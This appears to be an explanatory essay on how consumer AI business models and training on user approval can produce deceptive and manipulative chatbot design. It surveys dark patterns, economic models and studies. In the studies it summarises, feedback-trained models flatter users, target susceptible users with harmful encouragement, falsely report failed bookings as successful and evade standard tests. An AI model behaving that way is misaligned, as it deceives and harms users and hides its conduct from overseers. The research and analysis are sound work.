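# How platform business models shape deceptive and manipulative AI design in consumer products

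## How consumer AI products earn money and what manipulative design is

Consumer AI products are the chatbots, companions, shopping assistants and recommendation systems that companies offer to the general public. ChatGPT, a chatbot from the US company OpenAI, has more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Many people use such products for free, but the companies still have to earn money. People disagree about whether the ways companies earn it lead them to build AI that deceives or manipulates its users. Some blame the revenue model, which is how a product earns money. Others blame training, because developers adjust their models toward answers that users approve of, and users tend to approve of flattery. Still others think the market corrects most of the problem by itself, because people leave products that treat them badly.

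### What each revenue model pays for

Advertisers pay for users' attention and for what users do after seeing an ad. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a plan to show ads on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription, but not on more expensive tiers such as Plus. Most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as a sale. When advertisers pay per click, a long conversation is worth more only because it leaves room for more ads, and a two-minute conversation that ends in a click can be worth more than an hour-long one that doesn't. This complicates the common assumption that advertising rewards long sessions.

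A company that sells subscriptions earns more from each customer the longer they stay. Suppose a constant share of subscribers, *c*, leaves each month (companies call this churn). The average subscriber then stays 1/*c* months and brings in the monthly price divided by *c*. At $8 a month, cutting churn from 10% to 8% raises the revenue from an average subscriber by a quarter, from $80 to $100, with no new customers and no price rise. A company can achieve this by improving the product or by making it unpleasant to leave, and the revenue figures look the same either way.

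In-app purchases pay for single items. Replika, for example, is a companion chatbot, one that acts as a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship. Its users can buy clothes for their companion and furniture for its room, and they earn rewards to spend on these items by logging in on consecutive days. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the digital rights nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, describes this arrangement. Replika also sells a subscription. Such combinations are easy to find. ChatGPT Go subscribers, for example, pay every month and also see ads.

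Companies that earn retail margins or commissions make money when a customer buys something. In May 2026 Amazon replaced its shopping assistant, Rufus, with a more capable one, Alexa for Shopping (Axios, *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*, 2026). Amazon's chief executive told investors that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 40% more per order than those who don't (Customer Experience Dive, 2026). Amazon had earlier reported that Rufus users were over 60% more likely to buy something on the same shopping trip. Amazon tracks how much its assistants' users buy, but neither figure shows that the assistants cause the spending, because people with a big purchase in mind have more reason to ask for help.

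OpenAI tried a purer form of commission. Merchants on Shopify, a platform for online shops, were to pay it 4% of each sale made through a checkout inside ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*. OpenAI would earn $2 on a $50 order, and nothing if ChatGPT advised the user to keep what they already owned. OpenAI said that the fee had no effect on which products appeared, but this did not cover how sellers of the same product were ranked. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) reported that ChatGPT took into account whether those sellers had the checkout switched on. By March 2026 the company was moving payment back to retailers' own apps and websites, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans* (2026).

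Companies earn money from data less directly, by using it to improve their models and other products. Meta AI, the assistant from the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, is a clear example. Joshi and colleagues note that users cannot opt out of having Meta train models on their chats. Meta also uses the chats for advertising.

| Revenue model | Current product | What brings in the money | A natural figure to watch |
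|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | ChatGPT, free and Go tiers | Time with ads in it, and clicks | Ads shown, clicks per user |
| Subscription | ChatGPT Plus | Not cancelling | Share of users who stay or leave |
| In-app purchase | Replika | Wanting one more item | Purchases, daily logins |
| Margin or commission | Alexa for Shopping | A completed sale | Orders, spending per order |
| Use of data | Meta AI | What users disclose | Messages, settings left at default |

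### From a revenue goal to a feature

Nobody along the way from income to design has to decide to manipulate people. Take an imaginary companion app that earns from subscriptions.

1. The managers set a revenue goal: fewer cancellations next quarter.
2. Cancellations are slow to show up, so the team picks a measured target that moves daily and predicts them, say the share of users who write on at least 20 days a month.
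3. Engineers work against that target. They may run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of the app to random groups of users and compare the figure. Or they train the model, so that it produces more of the replies after which users went on writing.
4. A feature ships. In one version, the reply to "goodnight" is "goodnight". In the other it is "Already? I was about to tell you something." More people stay up with the teasing version, and that is the one the team releases.

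The choice of target matters a great deal. Messages sent and days active measure use, which is a poor proxy for benefit when a product can increase use without helping the user more. A company can choose other targets. OpenAI's January 2026 principles say "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports early results on user trust, how often people dismiss ads, and how relevant the ads are. If OpenAI uses those figures to decide what ships, that is a better starting point than use. Outsiders largely can't verify this, since in August OpenAI described its measures of trust and relevance as strong without publishing them.

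Training can lead to manipulative design with even less intent than testing can. Christian Zinke-Wehlmann, a computer scientist at Leipzig University, reviewed 28 studies of chatbots and manipulative design. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, Zinke-Wehlmann draws on a 2023 argument by Carroll and colleagues that a system may come to manipulate because its training objective, such as maximum engagement, favours manipulation, whatever its designers intended. This is a conceptual argument about what can happen, not a finding about any product on sale.

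Carroll and colleagues also describe a cause of manipulation unrelated to money. Models learn from human text, some of which is manipulative, and imitate it. In another of the reviewed studies, Krauß and colleagues gave language models neutral prompts to build websites. The sites consistently contained at least one deceptive pattern, such as a cue to fear missing out or an obscured opt-out, though no business had asked for one. A manipulative feature therefore does not prove on its own that a company added it to earn revenue. Joshi and colleagues respond that the patterns differ between platforms, which suggests that design choices play a role even where a model produces the behaviour. That seems right, but platforms also differ in their models and users, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of revenue.

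### Deception, manipulation and persuasion

Deception means causing a user to believe something false through a statement, an omission or the way something is presented. When Joshi and colleagues told Meta AI that they wanted to share a secret, it replied that the secret was safe. When they pressed for a promise, it answered, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul." Yet contractors for Meta have told Business Insider that they read intimate chats with its AI.

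Manipulation means influencing a choice by exploiting a weakness in how a person decides, without giving reasons the person could weigh. For example, the companion app Cute AI responds to a departing user with a plea to stay and not to "leave cruelly". The user need not believe anything false, because people who know they are talking to software can still feel rude about leaving.

Ordinary persuasion gives reasons. For example, when a user asks about an annual plan, a chatbot might answer that the plan costs as much as nine monthly payments, so it saves money only for someone who expects to stay more than nine months. The company may well make the sale, but the answer also gives the user a claim to check and a reason to decline.

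Many cases are borderline. An AI companion's show of hurt feelings is manipulation, and it is also deception if the user believes the hurt is real. ChatGPT accurately tells users how many messages they have left on its better model, but it also asks them to upgrade, and Joshi and colleagues class the combination as pushy. These definitions require neither intent nor harm. Zinke-Wehlmann cites work by Wu that compares some effects of chatbots to placebos, since users believe the system can do more than it can and may benefit from that belief. Calling this deception does not settle whether it is acceptable.

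### Dark patterns and the chatbot taxonomy

Harry Brignull, a user experience designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in July 2010, when he started a website to name and shame interfaces that trick people. The term now covers any design choice that leads users to act against their own interests or intentions by deceiving, pressuring or obstructing them. Dark patterns are also called "deceptive design" in EU texts.

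Manipulative design also includes obstruction. A cancellation process with a dozen screens is a dark pattern even if it contains no false statements and doesn't play on emotions.

Joshi and colleagues asked which of the known patterns could carry over to chatbots. They collected patterns that earlier researchers had named across many technologies, from games and social networks to virtual reality, and filtered out those with no bearing on chatbots. For the rest they worked out how each could appear in a conversation, looked for examples in current products, and grouped the results. They ended with 37 patterns in five categories:

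- Data and memory exploitation (9 patterns). ChatGPT saves chats by default unless the user deletes them or chooses a temporary chat.
- Informationally misleading design (8). ChatGPT's reminder to take a break has a large black button for "keep chatting", while the way out is small text that reads "This was helpful".
- User autonomy compromised for engagement (4). Some ChatGPT answers end in a teaser about a piece of information that the user can have by asking for it.
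- False social and emotional connection (7). A companion chatbot's messages describe a film that it "watched" and what it "liked" about it.
- Incentivized and coercive monetization (9). Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that turned out to require an upgrade.

Joshi and colleagues synthesize existing literature to show which patterns can apply to chatbots. They did not measure how common these patterns are or how they affect people. Their examples come from news reports, published complaints and their own prompts. They treat the results of their prompts as indicative, since the same prompt may produce a different answer another time. For some patterns, they have no examples. They found no company that makes users pay to keep an existing chat history or persona, and no evidence that companies time ads to moments of low self-esteem.

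Other entries apply the term loosely. Under "Privacy Zuckering" (getting users to share more than they intended, after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg), the example is that ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, responded to a question about furniture by asking for the room's dimensions and the budget, as a human decorator would. The list also includes hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that language models sometimes produce, though it is hard to see how a company gains from most of them. Joshi and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They consider many patterns harmful mainly in combination, and only some, such as playing on a user's emotions or slipping in a purchase, wrong in isolation. The taxonomy works best as a checklist of places to look, because a match with an entry doesn't establish that anyone was deceived or manipulated.

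### What a chatbot adds to older interfaces

On an ordinary website, manipulative design is built into fixed elements, such as a pre-ticked box or a grey button. In a chatbot, the conversation itself can be manipulative.

Chatbots with memory keep what people have told them, often things they would not type into a shop's search bar. In one of the taxonomy's hypothetical examples, a chatbot brings up a user's past loneliness to keep the conversation going. Memory also makes a chatbot harder to leave. One academic lost two years of work after switching off ChatGPT's data consent option, because the system deleted the whole chat history.

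Websites have long practised profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer someone's traits, interests or weaknesses, mostly to choose which ad to show. A chatbot can also tailor the argument itself to the person, and try again with different words if the first attempt fails.

A chatbot's human manner can also make it manipulative. In a study by Alberts and colleagues that Zinke-Wehlmann reviews, participants described agents that played on their emotions, were pushy, mothered them or turned passive-aggressive. Another of the reviewed studies compared news chatbots with static articles, and participants were significantly more likely to adopt a biased or malicious narrative when it came from the chatbot. Designers cannot simply remove the human manner, because it is also much of what makes the product pleasant and easy to use. The problem extends beyond companion apps, since people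 turn to general chatbots for company too. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that separating the two kinds of product is "not meaningful from a policy standpoint".

The hardest part of checking on companies is probably that no two users get the same answers from a chatbot. An investigator can take a screenshot of a cancellation page and be fairly confident that other customers see something similar. A chatbot's reply depends on its training, the system prompt (instructions from the operator that users normally cannot see), any stored information about the user, and the user's exact words. Automated tools have become good at finding dark patterns on fixed pages. The best in Zinke-Wehlmann's review, by Lin and colleagues, scores 0.88 on a scale where 1 means no missed patterns and no false alarms. But most such tools cannot follow an interaction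 as it unfolds. Kran and colleagues built a benchmark that tests language models in conversation for six behaviours, including brand bias, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) and attempts to retain the user. Such a benchmark gives each model the same prompts, but a person with two years of stored conversations may get quite different replies.

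## The case that revenue models cause manipulative design

The best-known version of this view comes from Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard professor who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism". Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes a business that Google pioneered and Facebook took up. Companies record more about people's behaviour than they need to run the service, use the extra data to predict what people will do next, and sell the predictions to advertisers. Predictions are worth more if they come true, so companies also learn to change behaviour. On this account, better managers would not fix the problem. Zuboff compares asking such a company for privacy to asking Henry Ford to build each Model T by hand, because the company could not agree without becoming a different business. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, objects to extractive business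 models on similar grounds.

The legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar argued more generally in 1999 that if people behave irrationally in predictable ways, others "will exploit those tendencies for gain". A company that declines to do so will earn less than a rival that does, so people who hold this view tend not to care much about any particular company's intentions.

Some design researchers describe the same process as a loop. In the account given by *Attention is all they need* (2024), people's use of a platform produces data, and the company mines the data to build an interface that keeps them there longer, which produces more data. Advertising pays for the loop. *A Necessary Evil* (2026) reports that researchers have found it easier to show how dependence on advertising affects design than to show that users are addicted. It cites a review of 43 papers by Monge Roffarello and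 colleagues, who identified eleven designs that capture attention by exploiting psychological weaknesses.

It's less clear that this research establishes the economic cause. In *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon*, Baroni, Puska and Pereira (2026) define deceptive patterns as intentional choices that benefit someone else at the user's expense, unlike bad designs that result from a designer's inexperience. Because this definition requires a beneficiary, finding one is not evidence about why companies make deceptive patterns. Baroni and colleagues also complain that existing studies often ignore who created or funded the patterns they catalogue. Economic theory is more useful for explaining how revenue could produce manipulation.

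### When more data helps users and when it harms them

Changing someone's behaviour can help them, for example when a recommendation leads them to a better product. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) ask when it does harm. In their model, a platform sells to one user and chooses which product to offer and at what price. Each product is either good for this user (worth 1) or bad (worth 0), and at the start nobody knows which. A user who keeps buying a bad product eventually gets bad news about it. But some bad products are "glossy", meaning that something such as attractive graphics, easy early wins in a mobile game or delayed costs hides the bad news for a while. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average.

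The user in this model knows that glossy products exist, so the absence of bad news only partly reassures them. Suppose they initially think that a product is as likely to be good as bad, and that half of all bad products have a gloss that lasts indefinitely. As time passes without bad news, their estimate that the product is good climbs from 50% toward 67%. The platform charges exactly what the user thinks the product is worth, so the price climbs from 0.50 toward 0.67, even if the product is glossy and has been worth nothing all along.

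Without data, the platform knows no more than the user, so it offers the most promising product until bad news arrives, then moves on to the next. With data on similar users, it can tell which products will be "glossy" for this one, meaning that their flaws will stay hidden at first. The price of a glossy product will rise while the bad news stays hidden, which gives the platform a reason to push it, but the user will stop buying once the gloss wears off. If gloss is brief, the platform does better by steering the user toward something good, and both gain from the data. If gloss lasts a long time, the platform gains and the user loses. A larger catalogue then makes things worse, provided that the user sees little difference between the products at first, because the platform is more likely to have something glossy to sell.

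So whether more data helps people depends on how quickly they find out they bought the wrong thing. Someone who buys a laptop with a poor battery knows within a week, while someone who buys a useless supplement or the wrong insurance may not know for years. If the model is right, a shopping assistant with excellent data could give good advice on laptops and bad advice on insurance under the same company and revenue model.

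The harmful result depends on users not realising how much the platform knows. If they did, they could treat any surprising offer as a trick, and the platform could not profit from its data. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues think it plausible that most people don't understand what platforms can infer, and that seems right, judging by how rarely people ask why they are seeing a particular offer. The model also has only one platform, which earns money from sales, so it applies most directly to shops and platforms that earn commissions. It doesn't compare advertising with subscriptions.

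### Advertising, subscriptions and naive users

In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025) compare business models for a platform that provides entertainment and can charge a fee, show ads for another company's product, or both. The ads sometimes give viewers the wrong impression of whether the product suits them. Sophisticated users know how often this happens, but naive users underestimate how often an ad will make an unsuitable product look good, partly because they don't realise how closely companies tailor ads to them.

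In the paper's numerical example, a product suits half of all users, and its ad looks promising to 70% of the users it suits and 30% of the rest. A promising ad raises a sophisticated user's estimate that the product suits them from 50% to 70%, and an unpromising ad lowers it to 30%, so the average estimate stays at 50%. Naive users think that only a suitable product can look promising. A promising ad raises their estimate to 100% and an unpromising one lowers it to 23%, for an average of about 62%.

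In the model, purchases rise in proportion to these estimates. Ads therefore help sophisticated users choose better without raising the total they buy, so the advertiser will pay nothing to reach them. All the advertising money comes from the mistakes of naive users. The result is this stark because of the demand curve Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues chose. They acknowledge that ads to sophisticated users might earn something with a different curve, but naive users would still bring in extra money through their mistakes.

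The platform then picks its revenue model. If naive users are only slightly wrong, it does best by charging everyone a subscription. If they are wrong enough, it shows them as many ads as they will tolerate without leaving. Sophisticated users pay for an ad-free plan, or leave if there isn't one. The advertiser raises the price of its product because naive users want more of it, and sophisticated users pay the higher price too. Both groups end up worse off than if the platform did not exist.

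Two consequences are surprising. Advertising becomes the more profitable choice when ads create more false impressions, so platforms choose it where it misleads users most. Adding a paid plan without ads can also leave naive users worse off. A platform that can offer only one plan may choose subscriptions to keep its sophisticated users, but a platform with two plans can sell them subscriptions and show ads to naive users. ChatGPT offers both kinds of plan, with ads on its cheaper tiers and none on Plus. This is weak evidence of manipulation, because a company would offer the same plans if its users differed only in how much they would pay to avoid ads.

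In a model by Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, a platform that can choose how misleading its ads are chooses the most misleading setting available. More persuasive ads let the advertiser charge more, and the platform takes a share. They also make naive users more willing to sit through ads, because these users believe they are learning something. The result doesn't depend on addictive features, since everyone who joins the platform in the model spends the same amount of time there.

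In a nine-year experiment on Facebook, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that annoyance at ads offset less than 10% of the benefit the median user got from the platform. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues reply that the main harm may come from prices and bad purchases instead. That is fair, but it means the experiment doesn't support their model either.

In an extension of the model, naive users become sophisticated after a promising product disappoints them, which makes heavy advertising less profitable. High user turnover limits this effect, and the paper cites industry figures suggesting that only about 5% to 8% of people who install an app still use it after a month. It's uncertain how well this carries over to chatbots. According to the paper, its framework suits pure search poorly because people there care mainly about the answer to a query. Chatbot users come with queries too, but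 many also choose between plans and chat for company.

### What competition changes

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) shows that users' ability to leave a platform that treats them badly protects them under some conditions and backfires under others. In the paper's model, a platform earns money in proportion to the time a user spends on it, and it chooses how "addictive" to be. A more addictive service is less worth joining, but once someone has joined, each extra minute is more tempting. Users anticipate this and can refuse to join. The paper's examples of addictive features are infinite scrolling and intrusive notifications. A chatbot that holds back part of an answer and offers it as a teaser would also fit.

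In Ichihashi and Kim's illustrative formula, a person spends about 0.69 units of time on a platform with no addictive features. If that person has time to spare, a monopolist makes the platform more addictive until the person spends 1 unit, or 44% more, and gets no net benefit. The monopolist stops there because making it any more addictive would drive the person away. A rival can improve matters because the person can then go elsewhere, so each platform has to offer something better than the monopolist did.

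If a user has very little free time and would spend all of it on the platform anyway, a monopolist gains nothing from addictive features, so it leaves them out. If a rival enters, both platforms add such features to take time from each other. The user is then worse off than under monopoly, and the platforms gain nothing overall because they are dividing up the same hours.

This depends on people using several services at once. If each person could join only one, competing platforms would drop addictive features entirely to be chosen. A chatbot company might therefore behave differently if it competes mainly to be someone's only assistant than if it competes for time that person could also spend on YouTube and a companion app.

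Competition also has mixed effects on misleading ads. In the model by Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, two rival platforms undercut each other's subscription fees until the fees reach zero. Advertising is then their only source of profit, provided ads are informative enough to affect what people buy. Naive users see fewer ads than under monopoly, but each ad is just as misleading. Competition between advertisers doesn't help much either. Two sellers of identical products would normally cut their prices to cost, but ads leave people with different impressions of the two products, so both sellers can charge more.

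Ichihashi and Kim also find that platforms include no addictive features when they charge a fixed price and earn nothing from attention. This is the clearest theoretical support for blaming advertising. But if users have a fixed amount of time and at least two platforms compete, users are better off with the free, addictive services than with the paid ones. With the same formula, two platforms and one unit of time, the user's net benefit is about 0.56 when the services are free and 0.48 when they charge. The paid services are better, but their fees exceed the value of the improvement to users. So even if advertising does cause addictive design, users would not necessarily gain from a switch to subscriptions.

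### A worked example

The same feature can raise profit under one revenue model and lower it under another. In a hypothetical example with illustrative figures, a chatbot's average user spends 15 hours a month on it, and computing costs $0.05 an hour. The company either shows ads, which earn $0.10 an hour, or charges $10 a month. A proposed feature would add 20% to the time people spend but drive away 2% of users.

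| Monthly margin per original user | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 15 × ($0.10 − $0.05) = $0.75 | 0.98 × 18 × ($0.10 − $0.05) = $0.88 |
| Subscription | $10 − 15 × $0.05 = $9.25 | 0.98 × ($10 − 18 × $0.05) = $8.92 |

The company with ads gains about 18%, and it would still gain if the feature drove away 16% of its users. The company with subscriptions loses money even if nobody leaves, because it pays for three more hours of computing and collects the same $10.

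Under the advertising model, the feature also loses money if the additional hours earn less than about 5.5 cents each. That could easily happen when advertisers pay per click, since someone chatting late into the night may not click on anything.

The subscription result is less robust because the calculation covers only one month. Suppose that 10% of subscribers cancel each month, so that the average one stays for ten months and brings in a margin of $92.50. The feature lowers the monthly margin to $8.92 per original user, but it might also make the remaining subscribers less likely to cancel. If monthly cancellations fall to 9%, the total rises to $8.92 / 0.09, or about $99. The feature breaks even if cancellations fall to a little over 9.6%, which is about four fewer a month for every thousand subscribers. A subscription company may therefore want the habits and attachments that come with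 time spent on its product, even though it doesn't want the time itself.

### What the view predicts

If revenue models cause manipulative design, the kind of manipulation should vary with how the company earns money.

When longer use means more paid ads, **advertising** can be expected to produce features that keep people using a product, such as teasers at the end of answers, notifications, and replies that invite another reply. Where advertisers pay for clicks or sales instead, companies can be expected to use less padding and push users harder to click.

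**Subscriptions** should lead companies to make cancelling difficult. In the example, keeping a user who was about to leave for one more month is worth $9.25 to the company that charges a subscription and $0.75 to the one that shows ads. A subscriber who has stopped using a chatbot but can't find the cancellation page brings in $10 a month and costs nothing in computing, while someone who has stopped using a free chatbot brings in nothing. Companion apps can also be expected to try to make leaving feel like a betrayal, since a user who stays out of guilt pays the same as a satisfied one.

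**Commissions** should lead companies to steer users toward products that earn a commission, and toward more expensive ones. At the 4% that OpenAI planned to charge merchants, an $80 pair of headphones would earn it $1.20 more than a $50 pair. Under the model by Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, steering should be worst for products whose faults take a long time to show. If a fault shows up within the return period, the company may lose the commission along with the sale.

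**Valuable data** should lead companies to press users to disclose more, through defaults that share data, questions that go beyond the task, and settings that make privacy hard to keep. Ichihashi and Kim show how this can happen with little or no advertising. In one application of their model, a platform demands personal data at sign-up, which deters some people but makes the service more personal and therefore more tempting to use. A company that also uses data to target ads or steer purchases has further reasons to ask for it.

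These predictions are about what is profitable, and a company can choose not to do it. The view implies that products with ads waste people's time more than similar products without ads, but not that every product with ads does so. Researchers can use company records and experiments to check whether companies actually behave this way.

### The objection from subscriptions

Critics of advertising often propose subscriptions as the honest alternative. The obvious objection is that subscription companies gain from manipulation too, and the worked example shows how little it takes for that to happen. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, paid platforms include no addictive features, but people decide only once whether to join. Nobody renews or cancels, so a company has no reason to make itself hard to leave. If the model included monthly renewal, the company would have something to gain from habit, guilt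 and a cancellation process with a dozen screens. The objection also holds that if every revenue model leads to manipulation, blaming the revenue model amounts to blaming the profit motive.

I think the best reply is to concede that subscriptions can also encourage manipulation, but maintain that revenue shapes design. A company that charges a flat fee has little reason to prolong conversations for their own sake, and one that earns its money from ads has little to gain from making it hard to leave a product people no longer use. This view would be in doubt if free products obstructed exits as often as paid ones, or if replies meant to prolong use were just as common where each additional hour costs the company money.

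One drawback of the reply is that Zuboff's argument, which is about selling predictions to advertisers, explains subscription traps poorly, since a gym can run one without any data. The reply also implies that moving a company from ads to subscriptions may change the kind of manipulation more than the amount. And the tests are harder to run on chatbots than on older products, because a company may use the same model for its free and paid tiers. If engineers train that model to keep free users talking, paying users will get the same teasers, and a comparison between the tiers will show no difference even though advertising was the cause.

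## The case that training on user approval causes manipulation

Some researchers think that training can make a model manipulative regardless of how its developer makes money, even if the developer is a charity. If a developer trains a model toward whatever people approve of or come back to, the model may learn to win approval in ways that don't benefit its users.

### How developers train on feedback

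A language model starts out by learning to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company does next with ChatGPT's models. It first trains them on examples of good answers. After that comes reinforcement learning, which works like this:

1. The model writes responses to a prompt.
2. Several reward signals score each response, for example on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and on whether users like it.
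3. The company updates the model so that it produces more responses like the high-scoring ones and fewer like the low-scoring ones.

The company decides which signals to use and how much each one counts. Some scores come from paid annotators and others from users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or pick the better of two answers. User feedback is free, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) notes that training on it also benefits companies commercially because it can increase use of the product.

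A thumbs-up records what pleased a user at that moment. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may enjoy hearing that it's a brave decision, and will click long before finding out whether it was a good one. Users also can't penalize errors they don't notice. If a chatbot claims to have booked a flight when the booking failed, the traveller may thank it and only learn of the failure at the airport. Training on user approval makes both kinds of answer more likely because both score well.

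Flattery also rates well in the human preference datasets that developers use for training, according to research summarised in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). One test it covers, ELEPHANT, measures how far a model goes to protect a user's self-image. The 11 models tested did this more than humans, by an average of 45 percentage points. In 48% of cases, they affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

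### Why behaviour can misreport what people want

A company could ignore ratings and watch what people do instead. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why this can fail even for a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. If a party guest eats nearly all the salad, the host would probably be right to conclude that the guest loves it and refill the bowl. If the guest eats nearly all the potato chips, the host may draw the same conclusion when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

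In their model, a person has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the considered side's preferences count as what the person really wants. The person goes through a stream of posts or videos one at a time. While the considered side is interested, each item is worth *v* on average. Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item, the considered side stays interested with probability *q*. But with probability *p* an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the person then moves on to the next one whether they want to or not. The expected length of a session (*T*) and the person's net benefit from it (*S*) are:

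*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers the ones they went through because they couldn't stop.

With *W* = 1, *v* = 1.4 and *q* = 0.8, a session lasts 5 items on average and the person gains 2 if nothing tempts the impulsive side. The platform then changes its content, and sessions grow to 7 items. If the new content holds people's interest for longer (*q* = 6/7), the benefit rises to 2.8. If it is only harder to put down (*p* = 2/3), the benefit falls to zero. The platform sees 7 items either way. If it then makes the content any more tempting, the person will stop visiting, even though sessions had been getting longer.

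In this model, the content that is hardest to put down may also be more valuable, so temptation is not always bad. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in such a case use and benefit rise together at first, then use keeps rising while the benefit falls.

People usually come to a chatbot with a question, so it differs from a feed, but praise still seems a fair candidate for the role of the chips, which people keep eating on impulse. In the model, a person's considered side decides whether to visit at all, so companies can judge the benefit to users better by return visits than by session length. But a return visit shows only that the person expects to gain something. If an update cut the benefit from 2 to 0.1, people would return just as often.

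### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a model on approval it can win by bad means. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback after each round of conversations until satisfaction stopped rising.

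Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings tested. In therapy-like conversations, the model began to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent. When it advised people who were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. It agreed strongly with users' political views, however extreme. In the fourth setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to discourage the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

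In the first version of the experiment, every user rewarded bad answers. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth, so Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of user. Background notes implied that one kind was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the other was independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Nobody instructed it to treat the groups differently, but doing so earned the highest score because they rewarded different answers. The result also held when the notes did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

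This makes the problem hard to detect. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after training, and the difference from the original model disappeared when 2% of users were susceptible. The attempted remedies did not work reliably. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harm but improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but the trained model then began talking people out of booking.

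The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. It shows what training can do if some people reward bad answers, but not how many people do. Williams and colleagues concede that the feedback in their advice setting is unrealistic. But they got similar results with models of up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the first model. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on real annotators' approval led models to mislead those annotators on factual and coding questions.

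To target susceptible users, a model must also be able to identify them. Paid annotators usually reveal nothing about themselves, so a model can only learn what works on them on average. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduces the targeting result and contrasts it with training in which the type of user is hidden. It cites theoretical work showing that such training optimises for an average over the types. If so, a model rewarded for flattering some users would tend to flatter the rest as well.

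Chatbots with memory have information about the person they are talking to. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real interactions from 38 people and found that models tended to become more agreeable when given this context. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases, such as 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This happened without any new training on those users' approval, so personalisation is a partly separate cause of flattery.

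### Training to win sales, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on the choices that businesses and campaigns care about instead of on thumbs-up ratings. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the sales task, a model wrote competing pitches for a product listed on Amazon, and 20 simulated customers with different personalities chose between them. They trained the model on the winning pitch and, in a second method, also on what the customers thought of both pitches. They did the same with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They also told the models to stay truthful.

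The second method generally won more contests against the untrained model. The table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, flagged before and after this training.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
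| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in social media posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten figures rose. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, a detail absent from the product description. But most of the increases were no more than a percentage point or two, and Llama's disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter even as its posts became more popular.

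The trade-off is also less clear than the headline figures suggest. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. In the sales task, the trained Qwen won only 50.5% of contests against its untrained version, yet it misrepresented products about 40% more often. The false claims evidently did little for sales, and some of the increase in misrepresentation may come from fine-tuning itself, regardless of what customers reward.

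El and Zou also showed people pairs of pitches from Llama, one written before training and one after. People chose the trained version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Training against simulated customers therefore made the pitches more persuasive to humans, though this doesn't establish that the false claims persuaded them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

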